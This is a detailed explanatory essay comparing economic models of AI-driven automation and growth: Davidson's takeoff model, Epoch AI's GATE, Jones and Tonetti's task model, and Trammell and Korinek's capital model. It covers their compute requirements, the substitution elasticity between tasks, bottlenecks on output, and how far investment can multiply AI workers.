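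According to Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report*, Cotra's median estimate was 10^35 FLOP for AI that would speed up economic growth about tenfold. Davidson raised it to 10^36 because AI that can do all cognitive work is harder to build. Epoch AI took 10^36.5 from the same report and lets users choose anything from 10^33 to 10^41. Both models' thresholds derive from Cotra's estimate, so their closeness is no evidence that either is right.

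Davidson's and GATE's thresholds are also further apart than they look, because they use different units. Davidson, like Cotra, counts effective compute in terms of 2020 algorithms. Epoch AI's GATE sets the efficiency of algorithms to 1 at the start of 2025 but uses Cotra's number without adjusting it for the later baseline. If the compute needed for a given level of performance halved every 9 to 16 months, algorithms became 13 to 100 times as efficient in those five years, and GATE's threshold is between 10^37.6 and 10^38.5 in Davidson's units.

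Bio Anchors also forecast when training runs would reach the requirement. Cotra extrapolated steady trends in chips, algorithms and spending, and her median date was 2053. With the same distribution of requirements, Davidson's median was 2043. His date is earlier because his model allows more spending on a single run, lets extra running time make up for missing training, and assumes that partly capable AI speeds up work on its successors.

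### From 20 to 100 percent of cognitive tasks

To predict partial automation, Davidson also had to estimate how much computing power AI needs to perform only a fraction of tasks. He weights each task by what people earned from doing it in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if firms would profit from reorganizing their work around the AI and could do so within a year. His best guess is that AI needs 10^32 effective FLOP to readily perform 20 percent of cognitive tasks, compared with 10^36 for all of them. The gap is four orders of magnitude, though he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

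The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that the evidence for this gap is indirect. Some of it suggests a small gap. Each doubling of training raised the rating of AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, by 300 to 700 points, and about 2,800 points separate an intermediate amateur from the best player in the world. AlphaGo could therefore cross that range with one to three orders of magnitude more training. Studies of brain size and IQ lead to a similar figure. If a 10 percent larger brain adds 4.5 IQ points, a brain ten times larger adds about 110, and under Davidson's scaling rule a model ten times larger needs 100 times more training.

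But these comparisons treat ability as a single scale, and AI is much better at some things than others. A calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do in their head, but it can only do arithmetic. Extrapolations of how language models improve suggested that they would solve the easiest of a set of tests with four to five orders of magnitude less computing power than the hardest, and the economy's tasks vary more than those tests do. On the other hand, firms often find it awkward to automate part of a job, so AI that could readily take over 20 percent of tasks might arrive only shortly before AI that could take over nearly everything. A gap of four orders of magnitude is a compromise between these considerations.

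The model fills in the rest of the curve by fixed rules. Each further order of magnitude of effective FLOP automates more tasks than the one before, and going from 1 to 20 percent of cognitive tasks takes half as many orders of magnitude as going from 20 to 100 percent. With the default values, 1 percent takes 10^30 effective FLOP. Davidson thinks the lower stretch is at least as long as the upper one, which would put 1 percent at 10^28 or less. He shortened it because the longer version gave implausible results in runs with a low requirement for full automation. If full automation took only 10^30 FLOP and the upper stretch were four orders of magnitude, the longer version would put 1 percent at 10^22. Developers had already passed that level, and AI was earning far less than 1 percent of the world's wages, which is about $500 billion a year.

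The time from 20 to 100 percent is then roughly the distance divided by the speed. At half an order of magnitude a year, Davidson gets eight years. His simulation treats investment more carefully, which lengthens the estimate to about twelve years. It also lets AI take over part of the work of production and research, which brings the estimate down to his best guess of five years. The median across his random runs is only 2.9 years, partly because he discards combinations of a low requirement and a large gap, which would imply that AI can already do more than it does. This reduces the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude. A tenth of the runs take less than 0.8 years, and another tenth take more than 12.5. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives another version of the results, with a median of 3.6 years and full automation in 2045.

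In these simulations, the number of AI workers rarely limits automation. Chips that can complete a training run of 10^36 FLOP in four months perform about 10^29 FLOP per second. If each AI worker needs 10^16 FLOP per second, the same chips can run ten trillion of them once training ends. The number of AI workers becomes the limit only if training takes so little computing power that AI learns to do the work before the world has many chips.

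### GATE's automation function

Epoch AI uses a simpler curve. Let C be the effective compute of the largest training run, including the boost from longer running times. The fraction of tasks that AI can do is

f = 0.1 + 0.9 · (log C − log C₀) / (log T − log C₀)

for C between C₀ and T. Here T is the requirement for full automation, 10^36.5 FLOP by default, and C₀ is the level at which new automation begins. Below C₀ the fraction stays at 10 percent, and above T it is 100 percent.

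The starting value of 10 percent refers to what computers could do before the current wave of AI, so it is not comparable with Acemoglu's 4.6 percent, which covers only what firms will newly hand to AI. The 10 percent rests on two pieces of evidence. First, computing had reached about 0.1 percent of world output by the 2000s, which in GATE implies that machines did about a tenth of tasks. Second, Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that automation changed the content of American work by about 10 percent between 1987 and 2017.

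Epoch AI bases C₀ on forecasts that AI will be able to automate a substantial amount of work within a decade. It expects training runs to grow by five orders of magnitude in that time if current trends continue. The largest run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the default C₀ is about 10^30.6. (The paper gives two slightly different values for the underlying ratio, and the other one would raise C₀ to about 10^30.9.) C₀ and T are six orders of magnitude apart, and each order of magnitude adds 15 percentage points to the task share.

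The computation needed to run the AI rises with the difficulty of the task, from 10^15 FLOP per worker per year for the easiest tasks to 10^24 for the hardest. Epoch AI based the lower figure on an early system for reading printed characters, which needed about a million operations per character, or 6 × 10^14 a year at 20 characters a second. For the upper figure, Epoch AI started from an estimate that the human brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP a second, or 3 × 10^22 a year, and added one to two orders of magnitude because it expects AI to be less efficient than the brain.

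The table sets out the two models' default values. The GATE figures for 20 percent of tasks follow from its formulas.

| | Full Takeoff Model | GATE |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Cognitive tasks | All tasks, including manual ones |
| Unit of effective compute | FLOP with 2020 algorithms | FLOP with early-2025 algorithms |
| Training for all tasks | 10^36 | 10^36.5 |
| Training for 20% of tasks | 10^32 | 10^31.2 |
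| Gap from 20% to 100% | 4 orders of magnitude | 5.3 orders of magnitude |
| Shape of the curve | Each order of magnitude adds more tasks than the last | Each adds 15 points |
| Running cost, hardest task, per worker per year | 3 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 | 10^24 |
| Running cost at the 20% mark | 3 × 10^22 | 6 × 10^16 |
| Training that longer running can replace | 1 to 3 orders of magnitude | Up to 2.5 |

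The models differ most in how much computation they assume AI needs to perform the easier tasks. At the 20 percent mark, running an AI worker takes about 500,000 times less computation in GATE than in Davidson's model, and different units explain only a small part of this gap. GATE's planner can therefore run enormous numbers of AI workers on these tasks once training has advanced far enough for AI to do them without extra running time.

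Both curves seem to require too much compute for the first tasks to be automated. Even if algorithms improved at the fastest rate in the studies Epoch AI cites, the largest training run at the start of 2025 amounted to about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in Davidson's units. His default curve requires 200 times that much for AI to do 1 percent of cognitive tasks. In GATE, a system from early 2025 could do nothing that computers could not already do, however long it ran. Yet judging by Anthropic's usage data and METR's software tests, AI was already speeding up or completing a noticeable share of people's work by the end of that year. Speeding up a task is less than taking it over, and training runs also grew during the year, but even with ten times more effective compute, both models would still have predicted almost no new automation.

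Full automation may still take as much compute as Davidson assumed, even if the first tasks were easier to automate than he thought. The gap between the compute needed for the first tasks and for full automation would then be wider than four orders of magnitude.

### A requirement 1,000 times higher

Davidson's model forecasts full automation of cognitive work in 2044, assuming an effective compute requirement of 10^36 for training AI to do every task. In his published results, raising that requirement a thousandfold, to 10^39, delays the date to 2050, and lowering it a thousandfold, to 10^33, brings the date forward to 2038. Each change moves the date by about six years because computation grows exponentially.

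Davidson also changes the gap in these runs, using three orders of magnitude in the easiest case, four in the middle one and six in the hardest, since a harder final goal leaves more room for AI that can do some tasks and not others. Widening the gap from four to six slows the transition. At his rough speed of half an order of magnitude a year, going from 20 to 100 percent takes twelve years instead of eight, before counting the acceleration from AI's own work. But the wider gap also makes full automation arrive earlier in the hardest case, because AI reaches 20 percent of tasks at 10^33 FLOP instead of 10^35 and so starts helping with AI research much sooner. With a gap of four, full automation in that case would have come after 2050.

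The same change in GATE raises T from 10^36.5 to 10^39.5. Under Epoch AI's default ratio, C₀ rises less, from 10^30.6 to 10^31.9. The dates below assume that training runs keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year, as in the trend Epoch AI used to set C₀, and exclude the boost from longer running times.

| | Default requirement | 1,000 times higher |
|---|---|---|
| Training for all tasks | 10^36.5 | 10^39.5 |
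| New automation begins | Late 2034 | Mid-2037 |
| AI can do all tasks | 2046 | 2052 |
| Pace in between | 7.6 points a year | 5.9 points a year |

New automation starts less than three years later, full automation comes six years later, and the pace drops by about a fifth. Keeping the gap at six orders of magnitude instead would delay both dates by six years and leave the pace unchanged. GATE's simulation reaches these milestones much earlier because its planner spends far more on computation than current trends suggest. Longer running times would also make every date in the table five years earlier.

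An error of a factor of 1,000 therefore matters less than it might seem, but the uncertainty is larger than that. Epoch AI allows for a range of eight orders of magnitude, which would take sixteen years to cross at the same steady pace. In Davidson's random runs, full automation arrives before 2030 in a tenth of cases and after 2100 in another tenth. Some dates are so late because spending on chips and research cannot rise forever as a share of world output, and progress toward a distant threshold slows once that share stops rising.

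Davidson also reran the simulation with a median requirement of about 10^31, for readers who found his 10^36 too high. The median date moved from 2043 to late 2033, and the median time from 20 to 100 percent fell from 2.9 years to 1.7. A low requirement makes the transition faster as well as earlier because it leaves a smaller gap between today's AI and full automation. It also means that the largest training run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips when the transition begins, so developers can close much of the gap quickly by using more of the existing chips.

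### Whether computing power is enough

Both models assume that AI can learn every task with enough compute. Epoch AI defends this assumption by citing the history of the field. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that take advantage of more computation have eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. Later research on scaling laws found that simple functions of computation predict the performance of AI systems very well. Epoch AI concludes that, after adjusting for better algorithms, few other factors predict AI progress as well as compute.

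This is good evidence that more compute produces better AI, but much weaker evidence for a particular curve relating compute to automation. Scaling laws describe scores and error rates, and it is hard to infer from these what share of the economy's work AI could do. Epoch AI chose its straight line for convenience, and Davidson describes his evidence on training requirements as extremely rough. Epoch AI also warns in its documentation for GATE that the model's quantitative predictions are much less reliable than its qualitative ones. It calls them conditional forecasts, which hold only if AI improves entirely through computation and algorithms.

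Physical work is the clearest difficulty. Davidson limits his claim to cognitive tasks but defines these broadly. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the leak, choosing a repair and deciding how to move their hands from second to second, but the model leaves out the manual work itself. The *Takeoff speeds report* acknowledges that a better version would add a second process, in which robots gradually take over manual labor.

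GATE puts all labor tasks on one list, where laying bricks differs from writing contracts only in its position. An AI bricklayer in the model costs only the computation needed to run it. A real one would also need a body, which a factory has to build and a firm has to buy and maintain. GATE includes ordinary capital, such as machines and buildings, but does not require more of it when AI takes over a manual task. Its task share is therefore best read as an estimate for office work that Epoch AI has extended to everything else. If robots arrive later than the software to control them, the share should level off well before 100 percent. Epoch AI's optional uncertainty setting lets the planner allow for such a plateau, but AI still automates everything in the simulation.

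Data, which both models leave out, may be a more general limit because it affects office work too. Davidson notes that, unlike some other inputs, the supply of high-quality data is not doubling every one to three years, and that the transition could be slower if data is hard to get. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) builds a growth model around this possibility. In the model, how productive machines are at a task depends on data about that task or similar ones, and such data comes only from doing the work. Records that help an AI build financial models do little for a surgical robot. Firms automate a task when machines become cheaper at it than people, so the model has no level of compute at which AI masters every task.

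If data about one task are useless for every other, complete automation depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, and on η, which measures how strongly more data raise the productivity of machines. Automation eventually becomes complete when σ is at most 1/η. If σ is higher, firms concentrate their machines on tasks that already have plenty of data, which generates still more data about those tasks, and people permanently keep the rest. Davidson's model and GATE both use values of σ below 1, which satisfy the condition for full automation if returns to data are diminishing (η below 1). If data from each task help with some others, so that a chain of useful data connects every task to every other, automation eventually becomes complete whatever σ and η are.

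These results imply that a shortage of data would delay full automation without preventing it, but the delay could be very long. With a fixed stock of capital, Farboodi and colleagues find that the share of tasks left to people eventually shrinks as a power of time. If it shrank in inverse proportion to time, for example, and took 20 years to fall to 10 percent, it would take 200 years in total to fall to 1 percent. In GATE, going from 90 to 99 percent automation takes about 0.6 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or little more than a year at recent trends. When Farboodi and colleagues let firms accumulate capital, growth becomes explosive even with strongly diminishing returns to data.

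Automation may also proceed unevenly. In one version of their model, a core of closely related industries with plenty of data automates quickly, while people still do most of the work in the rest of the economy. Machines in the core keep producing data, but little of it reaches or helps other industries. A single curve relating compute to the share of tasks automated, such as Davidson's or GATE's, could then fit programming and office work reasonably well but predict much too rapid automation in trades where few machines have ever worked.

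## How far tasks left to people hold back output

Output depends on more than how many tasks AI can do. If AI did half of all work at almost no cost, output might rise by no more than a fifth, or it might rise eightfold. The increase depends on how well AI's work can substitute for the remaining work and on whether displaced workers can help do what remains.

### The ceiling on output

Suppose that production requires a large number of equally important tasks and that people do all of them at first. Number the tasks from 0 to 1. Output is then

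Y = [∫₀¹ yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

where yᵢ is the quantity of task i and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This extends the earlier formula for machines and people from two inputs to many. When σ is below 1, the exponent inside the integral is negative. With σ at 0.5, for instance, it is −1, so each task enters as 1/yᵢ, which shrinks toward zero as the task becomes plentiful.

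Now let AI take over a fraction b of the tasks and perform them in unlimited quantities. Those tasks drop out of the integral, which leaves

Y = (1−b)^(−σ/(1−σ)) · y

where y is the quantity of each task that people still do. If displaced workers cannot change tasks, y stays the same, and output can rise to at most (1−b)^(−σ/(1−σ)) times its old level. If they all move to the remaining tasks, each of those has 1/(1−b) times as many workers, and the ceiling becomes (1−b)^(−1/(1−σ)).

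If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5 and workers can move freely to the tasks that remain, automating 30 percent of tasks can about double output, automating half can quadruple it, and automating 90 percent can raise it a hundredfold. If displaced workers stay idle, output rises to only 1.4, 2 and 10 times its original level.

The published models use quite different values of σ. Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026) sets it at 0.3 in its March 2026 version. By July they were using 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). GATE's default ρ is −0.65, which converts to a σ of 1/(1−ρ), or 0.61. The table shows the highest output each value allows, as a multiple of the old level. The figures in parentheses are the ceilings for workers who cannot move.

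| Value of σ | Model | 30% of tasks automated | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Jones and Tonetti, by July 2026 | 1.6 (1.1) | 2.4 (1.2) | 18 (1.8) |
| 0.3 | Jones and Tonetti, March 2026 | 1.7 (1.2) | 2.7 (1.3) | 27 (2.7) |
| 0.61 | GATE | 2.5 (1.7) | 5.8 (2.9) | 345 (35) |
| 0.67 | Full Takeoff Model | 2.9 (2.0) | 8 (4) | 1,000 (100) |

The models give fairly similar results at 30 percent and very different results at 90 percent. In an economy that also uses buildings and machinery, the ceiling applies first to the combined work of people and AI. With the textbook production function and a capital share of one third, multiplying that work by 2.5 raises output 1.8-fold at once, and 2.5-fold after capital has grown in proportion.

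Real tasks differ in importance, so Jones and Tonetti also give a version of the ceiling that uses a task's share of GDP in place of b and leaves all other work unchanged. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2 percent with σ at 0.5, and by less than 1 percent with σ at 0.3. They also consider AI that is infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they put at half of labor income, or a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, this would raise GDP by 19 percent, though they print 18.

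That figure assumes the displaced half of the workforce does nothing. If those people were as good at physical work as the people already doing it, the remaining labor tasks would have twice as many workers, and GDP would rise by 48 percent. Conversable Economist's *growth effects of ai modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarizes a similar calculation from a 2026 journal article by Jones, in which AI replaces half of all economic inputs and GDP rises by only 19 percent. That result implies a σ of 0.2 and no movement of workers.

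### Evidence on σ

Jones and Tonetti rely mainly on studies of how firms substitute machines for people. When machines become cheaper relative to workers, firms use more machines in tasks that are already automated and also automate new ones. The studies measure both responses together, but σ describes only substitution among a fixed set of tasks, so the measured elasticity between capital and labor should be higher than σ. A review by Gechert and colleagues puts that elasticity at 0.3, Young finds 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval find 0.5 to 0.7. If these are upper limits on σ, Davidson's 0.67 and GATE's 0.61 are at the top of the plausible range or above it.

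Their other evidence is that the share of American business income going to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, although computing power grew enormously. When σ is below 1, an input's share of income falls as the input gets cheaper. But the size of the fall is a poor guide to how far σ is below 1. If computing became a hundred times cheaper over that period, then with σ at 0.3 and a fixed set of tasks for computers, the share would have dropped to about 0.2 percent. The actual figure fits a σ of 0.3 only if computers also took over many more tasks, which is plausible but requires separate evidence.

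A low σ also implies that the economy is very fragile. Neely (2026), in *Automation gains are bounded. Automation failures are not*, quotes two results from Jones and Tonetti. A tenfold productivity gain in tasks worth 1 percent of GDP raises output by less than 1 percent, while a tenfold loss in the same tasks immediately cuts output by 68 percent. Both figures match a σ of 0.2. At GATE's 0.61, the same loss would cut output by about 5 percent. As an example of such fragility, Neely cites the November 2026 failure of Delta's system for calculating aircraft weight and balance, which delayed more than 1,000 flights.

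An airline can do little about a broken system on the day it fails, but over twenty years it can redesign its operations to depend less on that system. A growth forecast depends on the long-run σ, which is probably higher than the short-run σ. How much higher is uncertain, and the estimates from capital and labor are consistent with anything from about 0.2 to 0.6.

The elasticity between labor and AI may also change as AI spreads. *AI and Scale* (2026) models AI as having a large fixed cost for training and a small cost for each use, and applies this to computer vision. In the model, the elasticity starts above 1 and later falls below it. By 2035, 23 percent of firms automate, and because those firms are large, they account for 60 percent of employment. This elasticity includes decisions about which tasks to automate, so it is compatible with a low σ between tasks. Its fall suggests that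 estimates made early in the spread of AI could understate the later bottleneck.

### Automation in past American growth

Jones and Tonetti are the only modelers in this group who measure how much automation contributed to growth in the past. In their model, either machines or people can do any task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. The productivity of machines and of people can grow at a different rate in every task. Growth then splits into two parts:

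TFP growth = baseline + s_K · (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline is how fast people get better at their tasks, plus any productivity growth from other sources. The remaining term is how much faster machines improve each year than people do, multiplied by s_K, the share of income that goes to capital.

To use this formula, they needed to know how quickly machines took over tasks. They had OpenAI's Deep Research tool list the essential tasks in each sector and estimate, decade by decade, how far firms had automated each one. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. Each year machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks people still did.

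They also assume that the tasks firms automate next take at least as much labor as the average task still done by people. They justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people is often easy for machines, and the reverse. People need years to learn advanced mathematics but walk without thinking, because evolution refined walking over millions of years. Firms should therefore start by automating work that people do slowly and at high cost. AI's early strength in programming and the difficulty of building a robot plumber fit this pattern.

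Under that assumption, automating 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year raises the effective productivity of labor by at least 1.7/(1−σ), or 2.4 percent a year with σ at 0.3, because workers crowd into fewer tasks and get more of each one done. Effective labor productivity grew by 2.3 percent a year from 1950 to 2023, so automation explains all of it, and baseline growth was −0.1 percent a year or less. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year and capital's share averaged 0.35, so machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

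In another calculation, Jones and Tonetti let machines improve as they actually did but stop them from taking over any new tasks after 1950. At least 87 percent of the period's TFP growth disappears. Machines become extremely good at a fixed list of tasks, so those tasks become very cheap, and capital's share of income falls to almost nothing by 2023, compared with an actual 42 percent. For the same reason, if σ is 0.3 and capital's share is 42 percent, making machines infinitely productive in every task they already do today would raise output by only 26 percent. If σ is 0.61, it would multiply output by 2.3.

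These results depend more on the automation rate than on σ. If the true rate were half of what the AI tool reported, the minimum lead of machines over people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, removing most of the case for automation as the main source of growth. Changing σ to 0.1 leaves a lead of 2.2 points and a loss of 57 percent of TFP growth. A σ of 0.5 lowers the baseline to −0.9 percent, meaning that people and everything else apart from machines became less productive every year for seven decades. That is hard to believe, so if the automation rate is right, the accounting is some evidence that σ is well below 0.5. A planned follow-up would repeat the exercise many times to check how consistent the tool's answers are.

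### Simulated growth after 2020

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. The economy spends part of its output on new ideas, which improve machines faster than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They run the model with two rates of machine improvement, one based on private business as a whole and one based on the computer industry.

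If AI continues the pattern of private business, growth speeds up very slowly. Income per person is about 3 percent above its old trend in 2040 and 13 percent above it in 2060, and growth reaches 2.5 percent a year by 2075. The January 2026 version of the Jones and Tonetti paper had gains of 4 percent by 2040 and 19 percent by 2060, so two months of revisions changed the conclusion little.

Later growth depends on the last few tasks. In one run, machines eventually do every task, and income becomes infinite at a finite date. *Past Automation and Future AI*, Balsinde's (2026) summary of a talk the economists gave in February, puts that date about two centuries away. In another run, people always do 3 percent of tasks, and growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which the model assumes people improve. In the baseline run, the share left to people shrinks forever without reaching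 zero. The three paths are almost identical for the first 75 years.

Jones and Tonetti measure the strength of the feedback from output to ideas and back with a number, Φ. If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φ · n/(1−Φ), where n is population growth. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. In the baseline run for private business, Φ is 0.95 and n is 1 percent, so growth settles at 19 percent a year, but only after an extremely long transition. Because Φ is so close to 1, a small change in the inputs would make growth explode instead. Their approximate formula is Φ ≈ (0.5% + automation rate/(1−σ))/3%, where 3 percent is initial growth. Raising σ from 0.3 to 0.61 raises Φ from about 1 to 1.6.

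Growth would be much faster if the whole economy followed the pattern of the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people and took over about 4 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Growth would pass 6 percent by 2030 and approach 10 percent by 2040, when income per person would be 2.4 times its level on the old trend. Income would become infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always needed people. Jones calls this scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere" in his slides for a talk in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), which also show an even faster version, with growth reaching 13 percent by 2040.

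The dates in the fast scenario need adjusting because the March version of the simulation begins in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent a year, about twice the actual American rate. The simulation is better read as describing what would happen once machines everywhere began to improve like computers. If that began in 2027, growth would reach 10 percent around 2047.

Jones expects the real path to lie between the two. In the journal article, he adds that growth could exceed 5 percent a year if AI eventually automates nearly all the bottleneck tasks. He finished the article before Anthropic approached him about a job, according to the author's note in a Chinese translation (冷眸, 2026, *AI与我们的经济未来*). Since June 30, 2026, he has been on leave from Stanford as a paid employee of Anthropic.

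### Objections to the slow path

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (March 2026), Dominic Coey criticizes the slow simulations in detail. Coey accepts the paper behind them as an account of past automation but doubts that its model suits AI, partly because the model treats all ideas as a single stock that improves machines in every task at the same rate. In practice, a task attracts research when it becomes a bottleneck. As other work becomes cheap, spending shifts toward whatever people still do, and the reward for automating it grows.

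A low σ strengthens this objection. With σ at 0.3, the share of spending on the remaining human tasks rises quickly, and so does the profit from automating them. In the model, however, machines' relative ability follows a fixed ranking from the easiest task to the hardest, so a larger reward can speed up progress along the whole ranking but cannot move a valuable task forward in it. Some tasks may also remain hard to automate despite a determined effort. Jones notes in his slides that self-driving cars have taken more than twenty years since the American government's robot car race of 2005.

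Coey also proposes treating AI as a separate kind of worker, with its own productivity in each task and a population that grows through investment in AI. Slow-growing human labor holds back output the most in the model, so a fast-growing substitute could remove that constraint. But the model already lets machines fully replace people within a task, and its capital could include the chips that run AI. Separate AI workers make a difference only if they can do tasks that the model reserves for people, or if their numbers grow faster than ordinary capital. Both are plausible for AI that learns new work as a person does.

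Another objection is that the model assigns each task to either people or machines, so a better computer never makes a person better at a task. If AI makes nurses and negotiators more productive at the work they keep, their productivity will grow faster than the assumed 0.5 percent a year. Growth would then settle at a higher rate, even if people always kept some tasks. Coey also thinks data from the past forty years cannot reflect how AI might change research.

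The March 29 version of the paper, published eighteen days after Coey's essay, includes the fast scenario that the January version lacked. That scenario allows a sharp break from past trends, which partly addresses the complaint about relying on them. The model still has a single stock of ideas and no separate AI workers.

Bayesian Investor's July criticism is more specific about dates. Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, and attributes nearly all of the difference to when robots can do general physical work as well as people. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, such as calming a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring a renovated building or running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people around 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth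 requires. After that, energy and other physical inputs would limit growth, and the σ between human and automated tasks would matter little.

The post bases this date largely on how fast AI has improved at cognitive tasks, and assumes that physical tasks will follow. If they don't, the economy will still have many bottleneck tasks in the 2030s. Jones argues that growth speeds up substantially only once machines do the vast majority of what people do now, so a few years of progress in software alone would not be enough.

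### Fast and slow growth with the same σ

GATE also has a σ below 1, yet in its default run world output grows by more than 20 percent a year when AI can do 30 percent of tasks. At that point the ceiling is only 2.5 times the output of an economy with no automation. GATE starts with 10 percent of tasks already automated, and relative to that starting point the ceiling is only about 1.9 times as high. Growth can still be fast because the ceiling doesn't limit how quickly output rises toward it. An economy that grows 20 percent a year becomes 1.9 times as large in three and a half years, while one that grows 3 percent a year takes more than two decades.

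For fast growth to last, the ceiling itself has to keep rising, which happens as AI takes over more tasks. Let x be the share of the remaining human tasks that AI takes over in a year. If workers can move, the ceiling grows at a rate of about

x/(1−σ)

a year. This is the same expression that Jones and Tonetti use to measure the effect of past automation, so it allows a direct comparison with GATE. On recent trends in computing power, GATE's curve adds 7.6 percentage points of automation a year. When people still do 70 percent of tasks, that is 10.9 percent of what remains.

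| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Growth of the ceiling, σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7%, as in American private business since 1950 | 2.4% | 4.3% |
| 4.2%, as in the American computer industry since 1987 | 6.0% | 10.7% |
| 10.9%, on GATE's curve at 30% automation | 16% | 28% |

Replacing Jones and Tonetti's σ with GATE's raises growth by a factor of 1.8. Replacing their historical automation rate with GATE's raises it by a factor of more than six. Most of the disagreement about bottlenecks is therefore about how soon AI will remove them.

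Measuring from the tasks still left to people also avoids confusion over what counts as automated. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines already do 81 percent of tasks in American private business, because they include everything from tractors to spreadsheets. GATE's figure is 10 percent, a rough allowance for what computers did before the current wave of AI. Saying that AI can do 30 percent of tasks would therefore mean very different things in the two models.

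Output gets close to the ceiling only if AI does much more work than the people it replaces. Suppose σ is 0.5 and AI takes over half of all tasks, so that output can at most quadruple. If AI only matches the work people used to do on those tasks, output rises by a third, because the displaced workers move to the remaining tasks. If AI does ten times as much, output reaches 3.3 times its original level, and if it does a hundred times as much, output reaches 3.9 times that level. Most of the possible gain therefore comes from the first tenfold increase in AI's work.

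That increase could take anywhere from two to 64 years. Machines that improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as in Jones and Tonetti's private business case, would take 64 years to become ten times as productive relative to them. At the computer industry's 9.5 points, they would take 24 years. If the effective compute for running AI grew by half an order of magnitude a year, as Epoch AI assumes for training runs, the number of AI workers would rise tenfold in two years. Because GATE's easy tasks also need very little computation, its output can stay close to a ceiling that rises quickly. In Jones and Tonetti's slow scenario, both the ceiling and the machines' work grow gradually. As American private businesses automated after 1950, they spread their machines more thinly across tasks, and the effective productivity of their capital fell by 1.0 percent a year.

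Stricter bottlenecks slow growth in GATE considerably, but not to ordinary rates. At the pace in the table, a σ of 0.3 would cut the ceiling's growth from 28 to 16 percent a year. Epoch AI also lets users assume that displaced workers leave the labor force for good, which changes the formula to σ · x/(1−σ) and lowers the ceiling's growth to 17 percent with σ at 0.61. This explains part of the drop to 12 percent growth in the run that also used GATE's two other optional brakes. Epoch AI models only free movement and permanent displacement. Most real workers would fall somewhere in between, but modeling that would require tracking each worker's next move.

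The automation rates in the table, however, measure slightly different things. Jones and Tonetti try to count tasks that firms handed to machines, while GATE counts tasks that AI could do and assumes that the economy uses this ability at once. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas doubt that automation will spread that fast. They agree that AI's abilities are growing explosively, and show that a textbook growth model can turn this into explosive growth in output. But they argue that double-digit growth requires several conditions at once, including fast automation across the whole economy and continued heavy spending on the things that AI makes cheap. The spending condition fails when σ is low, because people then spend most of their money on whatever remains scarce.

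For the next 10 to 15 years, they consider growth of 4 to 5 percent a year a more reasonable baseline. With σ at 0.3, the ceiling grows at 4.5 percent a year if AI takes over about 3.2 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. That pace of automation is almost twice the rate in American private business since 1950 and the same as Jones and Tonetti's estimate for the software industry since 1987.

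## Whether investment can multiply AI workers

Output gets close to its ceiling only if AI does many times more work than the people it replaces, which takes a great many AI workers. Investing more can't quickly increase the number of people, but it can pay for more factories to make the chips that AI workers run on. Economists call machines and AI workers accumulable inputs because an economy can increase their quantity by investing part of its output. If labor becomes accumulable, saving affects growth much more than it does now. The models disagree about how much people would invest and how many AI workers the money would buy.

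### Growth when machines can replace labor

In the textbook economy, investment alone cannot keep growth going. Each new machine shares the same workers with all the earlier ones and adds less output than they did. Eventually the year's saving only just replaces the machines that wear out. Trammell and Korinek show that this limit disappears if machines can do everything people do. Total output is then what people produce plus what machines produce. As machines multiply, the human part becomes negligible, which leaves

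Y = A · K

Here A is the amount that a unit of capital produces in a year without human help, so it differs from the TFP in the earlier formula. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, capital and output both grow at

growth = s · A − δ

With a saving rate of 25 percent and depreciation of 5 percent a year, growth is about 3 percent a year if A, the annual output per unit of capital, is one third, and 20 percent if A is 1. If A keeps rising, growth speeds up every year.

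The slower case looks much like the present. GATE starts with world output of $110 trillion a year and capital of $450 trillion, so each dollar of capital produces about 24 cents of output a year with the help of human workers. Full automation therefore raises growth substantially only if it makes capital more productive or leads people to save more.

How productive capital becomes depends on what an AI worker costs. In one of Trammell and Korinek's examples, investors divide capital between ordinary equipment and robots that do the same work as people:

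output = TFP · equipment^α · (people + robots)^(1−α)

The table applies this to GATE's starting figures, with 3.6 billion workers and α at 0.35. The cost of an AI worker covers the chips, the robot body and anything else it needs to do an average person's work.

| Capital cost of one AI worker | A | Growth if people save 15% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $29,000 | 1/3 | 0% | 3% | 12% |
| $15,000 | 1/2 | 2.5% | 7.5% | 20% |
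| $5,300 | 1 | 10% | 20% | 45% |

These figures are based on the assumption that AI workers wear out at 5 percent a year. GATE assumes that chips wear out at 30 percent a year, so AI workers made mostly of chips would have to be even cheaper.

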